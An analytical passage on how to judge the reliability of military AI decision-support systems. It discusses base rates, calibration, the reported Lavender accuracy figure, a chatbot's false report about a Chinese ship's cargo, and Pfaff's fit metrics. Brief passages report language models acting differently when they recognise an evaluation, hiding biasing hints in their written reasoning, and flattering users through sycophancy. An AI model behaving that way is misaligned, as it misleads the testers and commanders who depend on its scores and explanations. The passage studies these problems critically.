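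Conditions can also change after testing. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked properly on the earlier rocket (Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). Hundreds more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

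Machine learning systems can also fail in a subtler way, by relying on incidental cues in their training data. In a well-known example that Durán also discusses, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Such a classifier can score well on test pictures that resemble the training pictures, then fail on a husky standing in snow. Similarly, a launcher detector trained mostly on vehicles parked on concrete could depend on the concrete. A new season, a different camera or a move to another theatre may remove the cue the software relied on. According to Durán, the success of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was also local. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

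Past accuracy also no longer reliably indicates present accuracy when a model is replaced or updated, because the record then belongs partly to different software. At the pace the Pentagon wants for new models, an operator could easily be citing the successes of a model that has since been replaced.

An enemy creates a harder problem than the weather does, because an enemy who learns what fools the software can deliberately produce those cases. The improved software from the earlier example finds 95 hostile objects and raises about ten false alarms. If the enemy sets out 100 decoys and the software flags 80 of them, precision falls from 90 to 51 per cent. Testers could not have predicted this from a test on randomly chosen objects, because its results apply only when nobody is trying to make the software fail.

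Sometimes a single error shows that a system's record no longer applies. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one rare but egregious mistake can be enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even though it barely changes the error rate. Durán finds this challenge compelling but defends reliabilism against it, attributing such mistakes to inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. For an operator, the importance of a mistake depends on what it reveals about the software. Confusing a half-hidden lorry with a launcher reveals little, but labelling a bus in clear daylight as a launcher suggests that the software is responding to something other than the vehicle, in which case its past successes may have had the wrong cause. A command would be wise to investigate that possibility before citing the software's average accuracy again.

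A language model may behave differently when it is being tested than when it is in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a November 2026 review, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently during it. But if the model works more carefully when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it performs in ordinary use, and more recognisable tests will not correct the error. Testers can reduce the problem by scoring samples of ordinary work or by making test cases indistinguishable from it. This is much less of a concern for a classifier that only labels vehicles.

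### The 90 per cent figure for Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure for a military decision-support system is the 90 per cent reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The officers also said that, about two weeks in, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the people selected and judged that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, after which the army approved sweeping use of its lists.

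If this account is right, the staff measured precision, which is the kind of accuracy an operator needs. They sampled people whom the system had already flagged, so the figure takes account of how rare militants were in the population. The sample was also reasonably large. If the system had correctly identified 270 of 300 people sampled, the true rate would probably lie between 86 and 93 per cent. At that rate, between about 2,600 and 5,200 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

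The larger uncertainty is whether the staff were right about the people they checked. They belonged to the organisation that wanted to use the system. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit itself reached the 90 per cent conclusion, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) stresses that nobody has independently audited the error rate. If the staff consulted the same phone records and contacts that had produced the scores, a coincidence that misled the software could also have misled them, and the check would then have overstated the system's accuracy.

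A strike also requires stronger grounds than affiliation with a militant group. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked people who had only a loose connection to such a group, or none. One officer, whom Common Dreams quotes from the investigation, said that targets often passed their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger, who was then bombed at home, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not necessarily reveal who had his phone on the night of the attack. The 90 per cent figure also leaves out the militants whom the system missed and the relatives and neighbours in the house.

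At best, the figure applies to the list as it was when the staff sampled it. In netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak says that everyone in Gaza was scored from 1 to 100 and that people above an adjustable threshold became targets. He says that when the army had hit its initial targets and still had aircraft ready, it lowered the threshold to obtain more. Rehak and Woodcock rely largely on journalists' anonymous sources, so their account does not independently confirm the reporting. But if it is correct, the later lists would have been less accurate. Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. If a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom 60 per cent are militants, the share of militants on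 the whole list falls to 75 per cent.

Rehak also says that the system learned from a few confirmed militants and many people whose status was unknown. Such data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot count from them how often the system flags a civilian. They have to estimate the rate or separately establish the status of some of the people.

Lavender's accuracy could plausibly have fallen as the war changed how people in Gaza behaved. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch's analysis of Israeli military publications, which *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises, found methods that could treat repeated changes of phone or address as signs of membership in an armed group. Displaced civilians also borrow phones and move repeatedly. However, Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly which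 data Lavender used, and no one has shown that its accuracy fell.

In a statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender simply a database and said that analysts must independently verify every target. The statement gives no other accuracy figure. Critics of the reporting also object to its sources. In Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*, Shlomi Ben-Meir of the media-monitoring group CAMERA criticizes a 2026 documentary on the subject, arguing that nobody can identify these witnesses or compare their claims with particular orders or strikes.

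That is a fair reason to treat 90 per cent only as a reported figure. Outsiders cannot verify the opposite account either, because they cannot inspect the military's records. The disagreement also affects what the number would mean if it were accurate. If analysts investigated each person independently, as the military says they must, 90 per cent is the accuracy of a list of leads, and the people attacked may have included fewer mistakes. If analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was male, as one of Abraham's sources said, the figure is close to the accuracy of the strikes themselves.

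A high accuracy rate also doesn't measure how many people an army attacks. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the accuracy of individual strikes became a reason to carry out many more of them. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes and identifies 80 per cent of its targets correctly. It hits 200 wrong targets. If better software raises the rate to 90 per cent and the army makes 10,000 strikes, it hits 1,000 wrong targets. An operator judging one recommendation can reasonably welcome the improvement, but a government deciding whether to adopt the system should also consider the total number of wrong targets.

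### What a useful test record would contain

For engineers, validating a model involves more than reporting a single accuracy percentage. Durán and Formanek cite three tasks: measuring the model's accuracy against observations, extending the result to the conditions of intended use, and deciding whether that accuracy is sufficient there. To help an operator with all three, a record of past accuracy would first identify the exact software version and the threshold at which it raises a flag, because changing either changes the error rates.

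It would then give separate counts for hostile and harmless objects, broken down by the conditions that affect errors, such as terrain, season, sensor and concealment. "Forty-one of 50 flags in snow were launchers" is more useful than "94 per cent accurate", because the operator can see the rate and how few cases it is based on. Testers should also report decoys separately, since those results depend on how hard someone tried to fool the software.

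The record should also explain how the testers determined the correct answers. Ideally, they would have used evidence the software did not have and decided each case before seeing its answer. Testers can inspect a vehicle on a training range, but their only reference for whether a person belongs to an armed group may be another intelligence assessment, and the record should make that clear. It should also describe the worst mistakes individually, because an average hides them.

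Finally, the unit needs an estimate of the base rate where it is working. It can avoid some of the guesswork by regularly checking a random sample of current flags against another source. This measures local precision directly, though the unit's own actions can distort the data. The unit also needs to check a sample of unflagged objects to learn what the software misses.

Past accuracy is a strong ground for trusting outputs that are numerous, alike and easy to check, such as identifications of a common vehicle type from a familiar sensor. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts the reliability standard for such classifiers because people can in principle verify an identification and retrain a model that gets it wrong. Past accuracy is a much weaker ground for trusting inferences about who someone is or whom they work for, and Pfaff considers it least helpful for plans and forecasts.

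Checkers can compare each statement in a language model's intelligence summary with its source, but the accuracy rate per statement may mislead readers about the whole summary. If a summary contains 20 statements, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67 per cent. A single wrong statement can be the important one, as when a chatbot falsely reported that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear parts.

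## Reasons, sources and confidence given with a recommendation

A test record describes how a system performs across a whole class of outputs, but an operator has to judge each output individually. Most decision-support software provides information to help with this, such as the estimated probability that the output is right, a few lines of reasoning, or links to the underlying material. This information can alert an operator that an image was hard to interpret or that a claim rests on a single informant, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing.

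### Confidence scores

When a classifier labels a shape "launcher, 0.9", it computes the score from the same image as the label, and by much the same process. The score is calibrated if about 90 in every 100 shapes scored at 0.9 are launchers. Nobody can tell this from one screen, so a unit has to collect past outputs, group them by score and count how many in each group were correct. If 200 labels scored about 0.9 and 150 were correct, a score of 0.9 on that system means roughly a 75 per cent chance of being right. An operator who needs a 90 per cent chance before recommending a strike should hold back, even though the display shows 0.9.

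Engineers can correct a consistent error of this kind by rescaling the scores. But a calibrated score can still be useless for judging a single case. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and shows 0.8 beside every output, its scores are perfectly calibrated but do not help the operator identify the 20 per cent that are wrong.

Calibration also depends on how common launchers are. Suppose developers calibrated a detector on images in which half the objects were launchers, and a unit then uses it where one object in 100 is. In the developers' set the odds of a launcher were 1 to 1 before anyone examined the image, and 9 to 1 after a score of 0.9, so an image with that score multiplies the odds by nine. In the field the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8 per cent. The screen still shows 0.9. (This assumes that launchers and other objects look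 the same in both places and only the mix has changed.)

Engineers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, or by asking it how sure it is. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reviews the research on both methods. On questions with known answers, a model's stated confidence can predict whether it is right, and may be better calibrated than the word probabilities. But models are often overconfident, and the quality of their estimates varies with the model, the task and how the question is asked. Researchers need known answers to measure calibration, so good calibration on factual questions is weak evidence about a model's confidence in a recommendation that nobody can mark right or wrong.

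Intelligence reports usually express confidence in words. When a human analyst writes "high confidence", the phrase is supposed to reflect a judgement about how good the sources are and how well they agree. A language model can produce the same phrase just because such reports usually contain it. A reader who does not know whether the phrase reflects a judgement about the sources should give it no weight.

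### Explanations

An explanation may describe how a system produced its output, or it may only make the output seem plausible. Engineers can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier's label. This can reveal that a detector is responding to the concrete under a vehicle instead of the vehicle. It is less helpful when the highlighted area is the vehicle, because the highlighting doesn't show whether the detector can tell a launcher from a lorry of the same size.

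A language model's written explanation is itself model output, and Vardi and Sedoc point to experiments in which such explanations left out what had driven the answer. In one, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for instance by arranging worked examples so that the first option was always correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote plausible justifications for their wrong answers without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but an operator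 still cannot tell from a well-written explanation that something is missing.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the operator treats it as a set of claims to check. Suppose the software reports that a shape is 12 metres long, has a raised tube and stands at the end of tracks leading from a known depot. An analyst can measure the shape and follow the tracks. If the claims are true, they support the software's label for the shape, whether or not the model used them. The analyst cannot check a vague explanation such as "consistent with known patterns of enemy activity" in this way.

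Checking an explanation takes time, however, and people shown one may simply agree with the AI more often. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. It made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study did not test intelligence analysts or tasks where mistakes had serious consequences.

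A study closer to military work tested the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, a checklist that a team supported by the US intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security developed in 2019. MAST adapts the nine standards by which American intelligence agencies judge human analysts' reports:

- sourcing
- uncertainty
- distinguishing, which means keeping evidence apart from assumptions and judgements
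- analysis of alternatives
- customer relevance
- logical argumentation
- consistency
- accuracy
- visualization

A rater gives each criterion between one and four points, for a total of 9 to 36.

For *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two systems to test whether the checklist tracks people's trust. Facewise compared an identity photograph with a live one and recommended "match" or "mismatch", as software at an airport checkpoint might. READIT summarised and sorted news articles, reports and short posts for someone writing an intelligence report. Each system came in two versions. One had features designed to score highly on all nine criteria and gave users more information about how the system performed. The other had only the features the task required and worked more like a black box. The researchers recruited 177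 subject-matter experts to use and rate the systems, and measured their trust with two established questionnaires.

The experts generally gave the richer versions higher MAST scores, and those scores closely tracked their trust ratings. But the person and the system did not necessarily perform better together when scores were higher. The link with trust is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people gave both ratings and each checklist question came with a description of the feature meant to satisfy it. An expert who liked the system could easily have scored it highly on everything. Salehi and colleagues warn that some practitioners treat high trust as proof that a system is trustworthy, and the study's results are a good reason not to. A command could sensibly use MAST to find out what information a system fails to provide, but it should not use a high score to decide how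 far operators can rely on the output.

### Source references and leading questions

References can be better evidence than a confidence score or an explanation because they lead to material that the software did not write. The operator has to be able to open them, though, and she may not be able to if the source is classified above her clearance. The document also has to support the claim attached to it. A language model can cite two genuine documents for a conclusion that appears in neither, so the operator needs to know which statements come from a source and which the model inferred.

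A genuine source can also be out of date. Three US senators have cited public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in the strike at Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Including the data's date in the reference would at least give an operator a chance to notice that the data was old.

The number of references matters much less than whether they are independent. Suppose the odds that fighters are using a certain house are 1 to 99, and an informant reports seeing them there. If such a report is four times as likely when fighters are present as when they are not, the odds rise to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent. Now suppose five agencies each write up what this informant said. Someone who counts the write-ups as five separate confirmations will multiply the odds by four for each one, or by 1,024 in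 all, and arrive at a probability of 91 per cent, although the evidence still supports only about 4 per cent. Software that gathers documents from many databases makes this mistake easier, because it presents the five write-ups as five references, and some of them may be earlier machine output.

Andrew Moore, US Central Command's first adviser on AI, has described how a leading question can produce the same false assurance. His example, from an interview, is relayed by the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, which is not a neutral source on the American military. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. This person asks an AI to find evidence for the idea rather than to test it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm the suspicion, but the house may still be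 the wrong one.

None of the 15,000 items has to be false. The system has done what the user asked, which was to find material that fits and leave out material that does not. Young Journalists Club adds that many of the items might rest on one original source, but the search would be misleading even if they did not. What matters is how much more likely such a result is if the suspicion is true:

odds after the search = odds before × (chance of this result if the house is military ÷ chance of this result if it is not)

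In a district that drones have filmed for months, almost any house will have had vans outside, visitors at night and phones nearby. If a search on an innocent house would also return about 15,000 items, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the items barely change the odds that the house is innocent.

An operator can test for this by running the same search on some ordinary houses in the same district. If those searches return 14,000 or 16,000 items each, the count for the suspect house does not set it apart. If they return 200 each, the suspect house's count deserves attention, though its items could still be copies of one another. The operator can also ask what the house is used for without naming a suspicion, or ask separately for evidence that it is a civilian home. Wording matters especially with language models because they tend to agree with the user, a problem known as sycophancy.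 According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the US military knows about this weakness but does not yet have a sufficient fix.

### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), CNN reported on 18 September that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because a chatbot falsely claimed it was carrying nuclear parts. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the intelligence about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. A special operations command analyst asked the chatbot about it, then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

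Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. In the passage of CNN's article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two of them describe armed personnel preparing to board, and only two describe aircraft already in the air. Officials discovered the error only when they looked at the report more closely just before the operation, which they then stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

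The people involved did not all see the same signs of reliability. The analyst saw the chatbot's answer, which drew on real and secret material. That may have made the answer persuasive, but nobody has reported what the analyst thought of it. The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* treats it as unclear whether the analyst knew about it.

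The officials received the report in a familiar format. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes it as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit made sense when a person had to read the sources to produce such a report. Once software could produce one in seconds, the format was no longer evidence that anyone had read them. The subject may also have made the report more believable, since the United States was at war with Iran over nuclear weapons and a shipment of nuclear parts would have fitted what officials already feared.

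The format also hid which statements came from the intelligence about the manifest and which the chatbot had inferred from it. If the report had separated the two, as the "distinguishing" standard requires of human analysts, readers would have known which claims to check. They could have compared the claim about nuclear components with the original reporting before any aircraft took off.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. No public account explains what prompted the closer look, or which checks the report had already passed. US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it.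 The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate, in a letter that describes the hallucination only as "potential".

The public also knows about this report because officials caught the error. If a similar report led to a boarding that found nothing, or to a strike whose results nobody could inspect, the error might never become known. One near miss therefore doesn't show how often such reports are wrong.

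### When nobody can look up the answer

The ship had a real cargo, and somebody could have checked the claim against the original intelligence. Staff also ask language models questions that no document can settle, such as which of two options is better. Vardi and Sedoc propose judging these recommendations by how well they hold up when the question changes. They call this epistemic warrant, a term philosophers use for what turns a true belief into knowledge. In their version, a recommendation has more warrant if it remains supported across a wider range of reasonable situations.

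Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with four tiers of tests. The results make up a "reliance certificate". Suppose a staff officer asks a model whether drones or patrol boats are better for watching a strait, and it recommends drones.

| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Result if the model switches to boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
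| 1 | Wording only | Name the boats first, or ask which option is worse | No warrant |
| 2 | A narrower situation | Watching the strait in fog | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related situation | Watching any coastline, or a harbour | Basic warrant |

The earliest tier at which the model changes its recommendation determines the category, even if later results are good. A recommendation that stays the same through all four tiers has strong warrant. When the officer asks which option is worse, the model has to answer "boats" to stay consistent.

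Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven language models with 100 questions about everyday and professional choices, none with an answer that was easy to look up. Another language model wrote the variations. For 23 of 24 sampled variations, most human raters agreed that the variation was narrower, broader or equivalent as intended. The researchers also used ten sets of four questions, and experts had already placed one question from each set in each category. For all six models tested on these sets, average warrant never fell from one category to the next, and for five the upward trend was statistically significant.

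The researchers then compared warrant with agreement among people. About 21 people answered each of the 100 questions, and agreement was the difference between the two sides' votes divided by the total, so a vote of 16 to 5 gives 11/21, or 0.52. People tended to agree more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six, and it remained after accounting for question difficulty. The certificate also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

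This is reasonable evidence that the tests measure something real about a recommendation. It does not show that recommendations with strong warrant are good, since people can agree and be wrong, and Vardi and Sedoc do not claim that warrant amounts to truth. The questions also did not involve an enemy, secret information or lives at risk.

A result with no reversals is also weaker evidence when it rests on few tests. A model that changes its answer one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of giving the same answer in all ten repetitions (0.9¹⁰). The study used eight narrower situations per question. If one in ten of all reasonable narrower situations would reverse the recommendation, eight chosen at random have a 43 per cent chance of including none of them. An officer should therefore check the numbers of tests and reversals recorded on the certificate, as well as the category.

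Consistency is even less help when the model's answer rests on a false premise. Suppose the model has wrongly identified a ship as carrying nuclear parts, and an officer asks whether to board the ship or follow it. The model might recommend boarding every time, even when the wording of the question or the weather changes. Its recommendation would then receive a high category despite being based on a mistake. The officer has to check the facts in the question separately, preferably using a source the model did not supply.

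The certificate is therefore more useful for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting one. If the recommendation changes from drones to boats when the officer names the boats first, it is worthless, and the officer can tell this without knowing the right answer. If the recommendation changes only under a narrower condition, the officer learns what to check before deciding. For example, if the model recommends drones in general but boats in fog, the officer knows to get the weather forecast.

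## Plans and forecasts that cannot be checked in advance

A language model may recommend drones for watching a strait no matter how the question is worded, and the drones may still miss the boat they were sent to find. The officer who followed the advice could not conclude that it was bad, because patrol boats might have missed the boat too, and nobody can go back and test that.

When software identifies a launcher, an operator can often check the identification by looking more closely. A forecast made on Tuesday that the enemy will attack on Friday cannot be checked this way, because the event has not happened yet. Even Friday's events may not show whether the forecast was sound. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who claims a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. The loss alone does not show whether the general's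 judgement was flawed or the general was unlucky.

Plans are harder to judge than forecasts because their merit also depends on alternatives that nobody carried out. If one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and the only other has 40 per cent, the first is the right choice, but it will still fail four times in ten. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be good, with plans that succeed 60 per cent of the time, or poor, with plans that succeed 40 per cent of the time. After one failure, the probability that the adviser is good falls only from 50 to 40 per cent.

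A success can mislead in the same way. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, discusses Ulysses S. Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind, moved between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. Vicksburg fell, but the victory does not show whether the move was good judgement. Pfaff allows that it may have been a gamble made under political pressure.

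An operator can still check some parts of a plan beforehand, such as distances, fuel and marching times. Software can get these wrong too. According to Pfaff, the planning assistant Scale Donovan had no means of calculating movement rates or analysing terrain, so it would guess. An operator who finds an impossible marching time can reject the plan before the battle.

### Puzzles and mysteries

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer that more data and computing power can bring closer. The security scholar Gregory Treverton, who used the distinction before them, explains in a passage quoted by Farnam Street that a mystery has no definitive answer because it depends on the future interaction of many factors. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, but what an enemy intends, or how a population will respond to an occupation, is usually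 a mystery. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later illustrated Treverton's distinction with examples relayed by the Institute for the Future, calling Osama bin Laden's whereabouts a puzzle and what would happen in Iraq after Saddam Hussein a mystery.

Kay and King use the hunt for bin Laden to show that a question can have a definite answer that nobody can obtain before the decision. In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* recounts that the leader of the CIA team was 95 per cent certain that he was, most advisers said about 80 per cent, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama called it "50-50" and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

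It therefore helps to ask separately whether an answer exists yet and whether the operator can get it in time. If an enemy general has already signed an order to attack on Friday, a spy or an intercepted message could reveal it. If the general will decide on Thursday night, after seeing what the other side does, intelligence gathered on Tuesday cannot reveal the decision. Waiting for more intelligence makes much more sense in the first situation than in the second.

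### Pfaff's case for judging fit

Pfaff accepts reliability as the standard for puzzles, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. He objects to extending this standard, computational reliabilism, to plans and forecasts of intent. He argues that past performance gives little assurance in a new situation, that counting right answers leaves the process that produced them unexamined, and that an answer can be true without being useful.

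When operators have no right answer to compare with a recommendation, they tend to ask whether it agrees with their own experience. Pfaff thinks this reinforces their biases and makes them miss opportunities. At Vicksburg, Ulysses S. Grant saw possibilities that his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not. A headquarters that accepted only plans matching Sherman's experience would probably have rejected Grant's plan.

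Pfaff instead proposes judging people, software, data and procedures together, by how well they fit the environment where they operate. He compares a military organisation to a living thing. Human eyes detect only a small part of the electromagnetic spectrum and are sometimes fooled, but people reasonably trust them because they are good enough for getting around and staying alive. Similarly, a commander would trust a headquarters that notices what matters, forms sensible explanations and corrects itself faster than the enemy does.

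### Reasoning to the best explanation

Pfaff's monograph opens with a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. They look routine, but software flags their spacing as too wide for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences or a command post. They have the software look for radio and radar signals, supply vehicles and patterns of communication that would fit either explanation. It also searches earlier reports for a precedent and revises its assessment as evidence arrives.

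The soldiers are using abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If only supply lorries have three axles, this three-axle vehicle is a supply lorry. Induction generalises from earlier cases. Vehicles in a V formation have always attacked before, so these will probably attack. In abduction, a person starts from something surprising and looks for an explanation that would make it unsurprising. These vehicles are far apart, which makes them harder to detect, so perhaps their crews are trying to avoid detection. Pfaff stresses that such a conclusion is a hypothesis to test, and only the best explanation anyone has thought of.

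That limitation can be serious. Suppose the soldiers give a feint a 50 per cent chance, a screen for air defences 30 per cent, and everything else, including broken-down vehicles and a minefield, 20 per cent. A sensor then picks up radar signals from a nearby wood. They judge the chance of such signals to be 10 per cent with a feint, 80 per cent with air defences and 20 per cent with anything else. Multiplying each explanation's initial probability by the chance of the signals gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.04, so the probability of air defences is now 0.24 divided by 0.33, or about 73 per cent. If they had left "everything else" off the list, the same evidence would have given about 83 per cent, only because they had considered fewer possibilities.

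A 73 per cent chance is a good reason to send a drone over the wood. It is too low for a strike if hitting the wrong thing is nine times as bad as missing the right one, because the strike would then require a 90 per cent chance. The drone may also make part of the forecast checkable, since soldiers can find out whether there is an air-defence battery among the trees even if they never learn what the enemy commander intended.

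### The three measures of fit

Pfaff proposes 13 metrics in three groups. They are suggestions for designers and commanders, and the monograph reports no trial of them.

Representational fit concerns whether the team detects what is relevant and presents it in a form people can understand. For unusual patterns, Pfaff suggests measuring precision together with recall, the share of real anomalies that the software flags. Suppose an exercise contains 40 formations that the opposing players arranged for some special purpose. The software flags 50 formations, and 30 of those are among the 40. Its precision is 60 per cent and its recall 75 per cent. Engineers often combine the two in an F1 score:

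F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result here is 0.67. The formula weights precision and recall equally, so a unit that worries more about missing an ambush than about false alarms should look at the two figures separately. Pfaff also suggests recording how often the software receives data unlike its training data. If half of this week's images from the valley are unlike the training data, the operators should know that before they discuss what the vehicles are doing.

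Inferential fit concerns the quality of the explanations. Pfaff would have staff list the competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score each on whether it explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. For the valley, the list might look like this.

| Evidence | Routine movement | Feint | Screen for air defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, irregular spacing | Contradicts | Explains | Explains |
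| Radar signals from a nearby wood | Ignores | Ignores | Explains |
| No radio traffic from the vehicles | Ignores | Contradicts, since a feint needs to attract attention | Explains |

The screen is the most plausible explanation here. Staff would then check whether it fits what they know from other sources. If national intelligence shows that the enemy has no air defences left in the region, they have reason to doubt the hypothesis despite its good score. Pfaff's last inferential metric compares the result with the commander's threshold for acting, which depends on the risks.

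Adaptive fit, which Pfaff pairs with output quality, concerns whether decisions are timely and appropriate and whether the team learns from their results. If the drone finds an empty wood, one indicator would be how long "probable air defences" stays on the commander's map afterwards. Another would be whether the staff go back to the feint and the minefield or invent a reason why the drone missed the battery. Pfaff would have staff rescore all the metrics every cycle and watch how they change. The scores depend on accurate feedback, which the team's own actions can corrupt.

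### Whether anyone can measure fit before a failure

Staff can measure some of this in an exercise by having the opposing players write down their intentions beforehand, then checking afterwards which explanations were right. But this tests accuracy, the standard Pfaff wanted to supplement.

Other metrics depend on the judgement of the people being assessed. Operators score how plausible a hypothesis is, and Pfaff treats an output as intelligible if it leads to action that commanders and staff would judge effective. He also adopts Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz's "cognitive resonance", which measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This resembles the agreement with experience that he criticised. A language model that flatters a commander could score very well on it. Pfaff reduces this danger by requiring staff to consider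 alternatives, but resonance should not count as evidence that advice is good.

Psychology offers a better way to test judgement when the right answers are unknown. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, use consistency and discrimination as "silver standards". People are consistent if they judge similar cases similarly, and they discriminate if they judge different cases differently. Before any battle, a command could give several teams the valley case with the radar signals and several others the same case without them. If both groups were equally confident about air defences, the teams would not be using the most important piece of evidence.

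Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out. He also asks whether anyone could know that a team had achieved a reliable fit while the environment keeps changing. He answers that the fit only has to be better than competitors', not perfect, and that assessments should improve as software finds patterns in repeated use. This is reasonable for a headquarters that makes many similar decisions and survives its mistakes, but it helps much less with the first decision of a war.

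A rising fit score could also hide a decline in something the score doesn't measure, unless someone tracked that separately. In an account Pfaff retells, Natufian hunters in the ancient Near East learned that a few males could sustain a herd of gazelles, so they killed only males, preferably the largest. Smaller males fathered smaller offspring, until the herd was no longer an effective source of food. The method would have looked successful for a long time to anyone who wasn't tracking the gazelles' size.

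### When "successful enough" is not enough

Pfaff writes in his shorter commentary that trust can rest on "successful-enough" behaviour, and that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison does not hold for targeting, where errors can harm people other than those who make them. A wolf that misses a deer goes hungry itself, but when a headquarters wrongly decides that a farmhouse is a command post, the family inside suffers and the headquarters may go on winning.

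Being better than the competition does not solve this either, because the less reckless of two reckless armies would pass. A team could also improve its fit scores by deciding faster while making wrong strikes just as often.

Pfaff's framework partly addresses this concern. He says a system needs to incorporate legal and ethical constraints as well as facts about the battlefield, and he wants designers to mark the points at which a person must intervene. But he leaves open whether AI raises the standard of judgement that a commander must meet, and who is accountable when no single mind holds the knowledge behind a decision. None of his 13 metrics counts civilians harmed, so a command that used them would need a separate limit on such harm that applied however well the system scored on the metrics.

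A plausible theory about enemy intentions can justify moving sensors, warning troops or preparing a reserve, because these steps are usually reversible. Before a strike, an operator can still insist on answers to the factual questions within the theory, such as what is in the target building and who else is there.

### Scoring forecasts over many cases

One lost battle does not refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of victory. But if generals give themselves that chance in each of 100 battles and win 45, they are overconfident. Reliability can therefore be assessed for at least some questions that cannot be answered in advance, by looking at many forecasts together.

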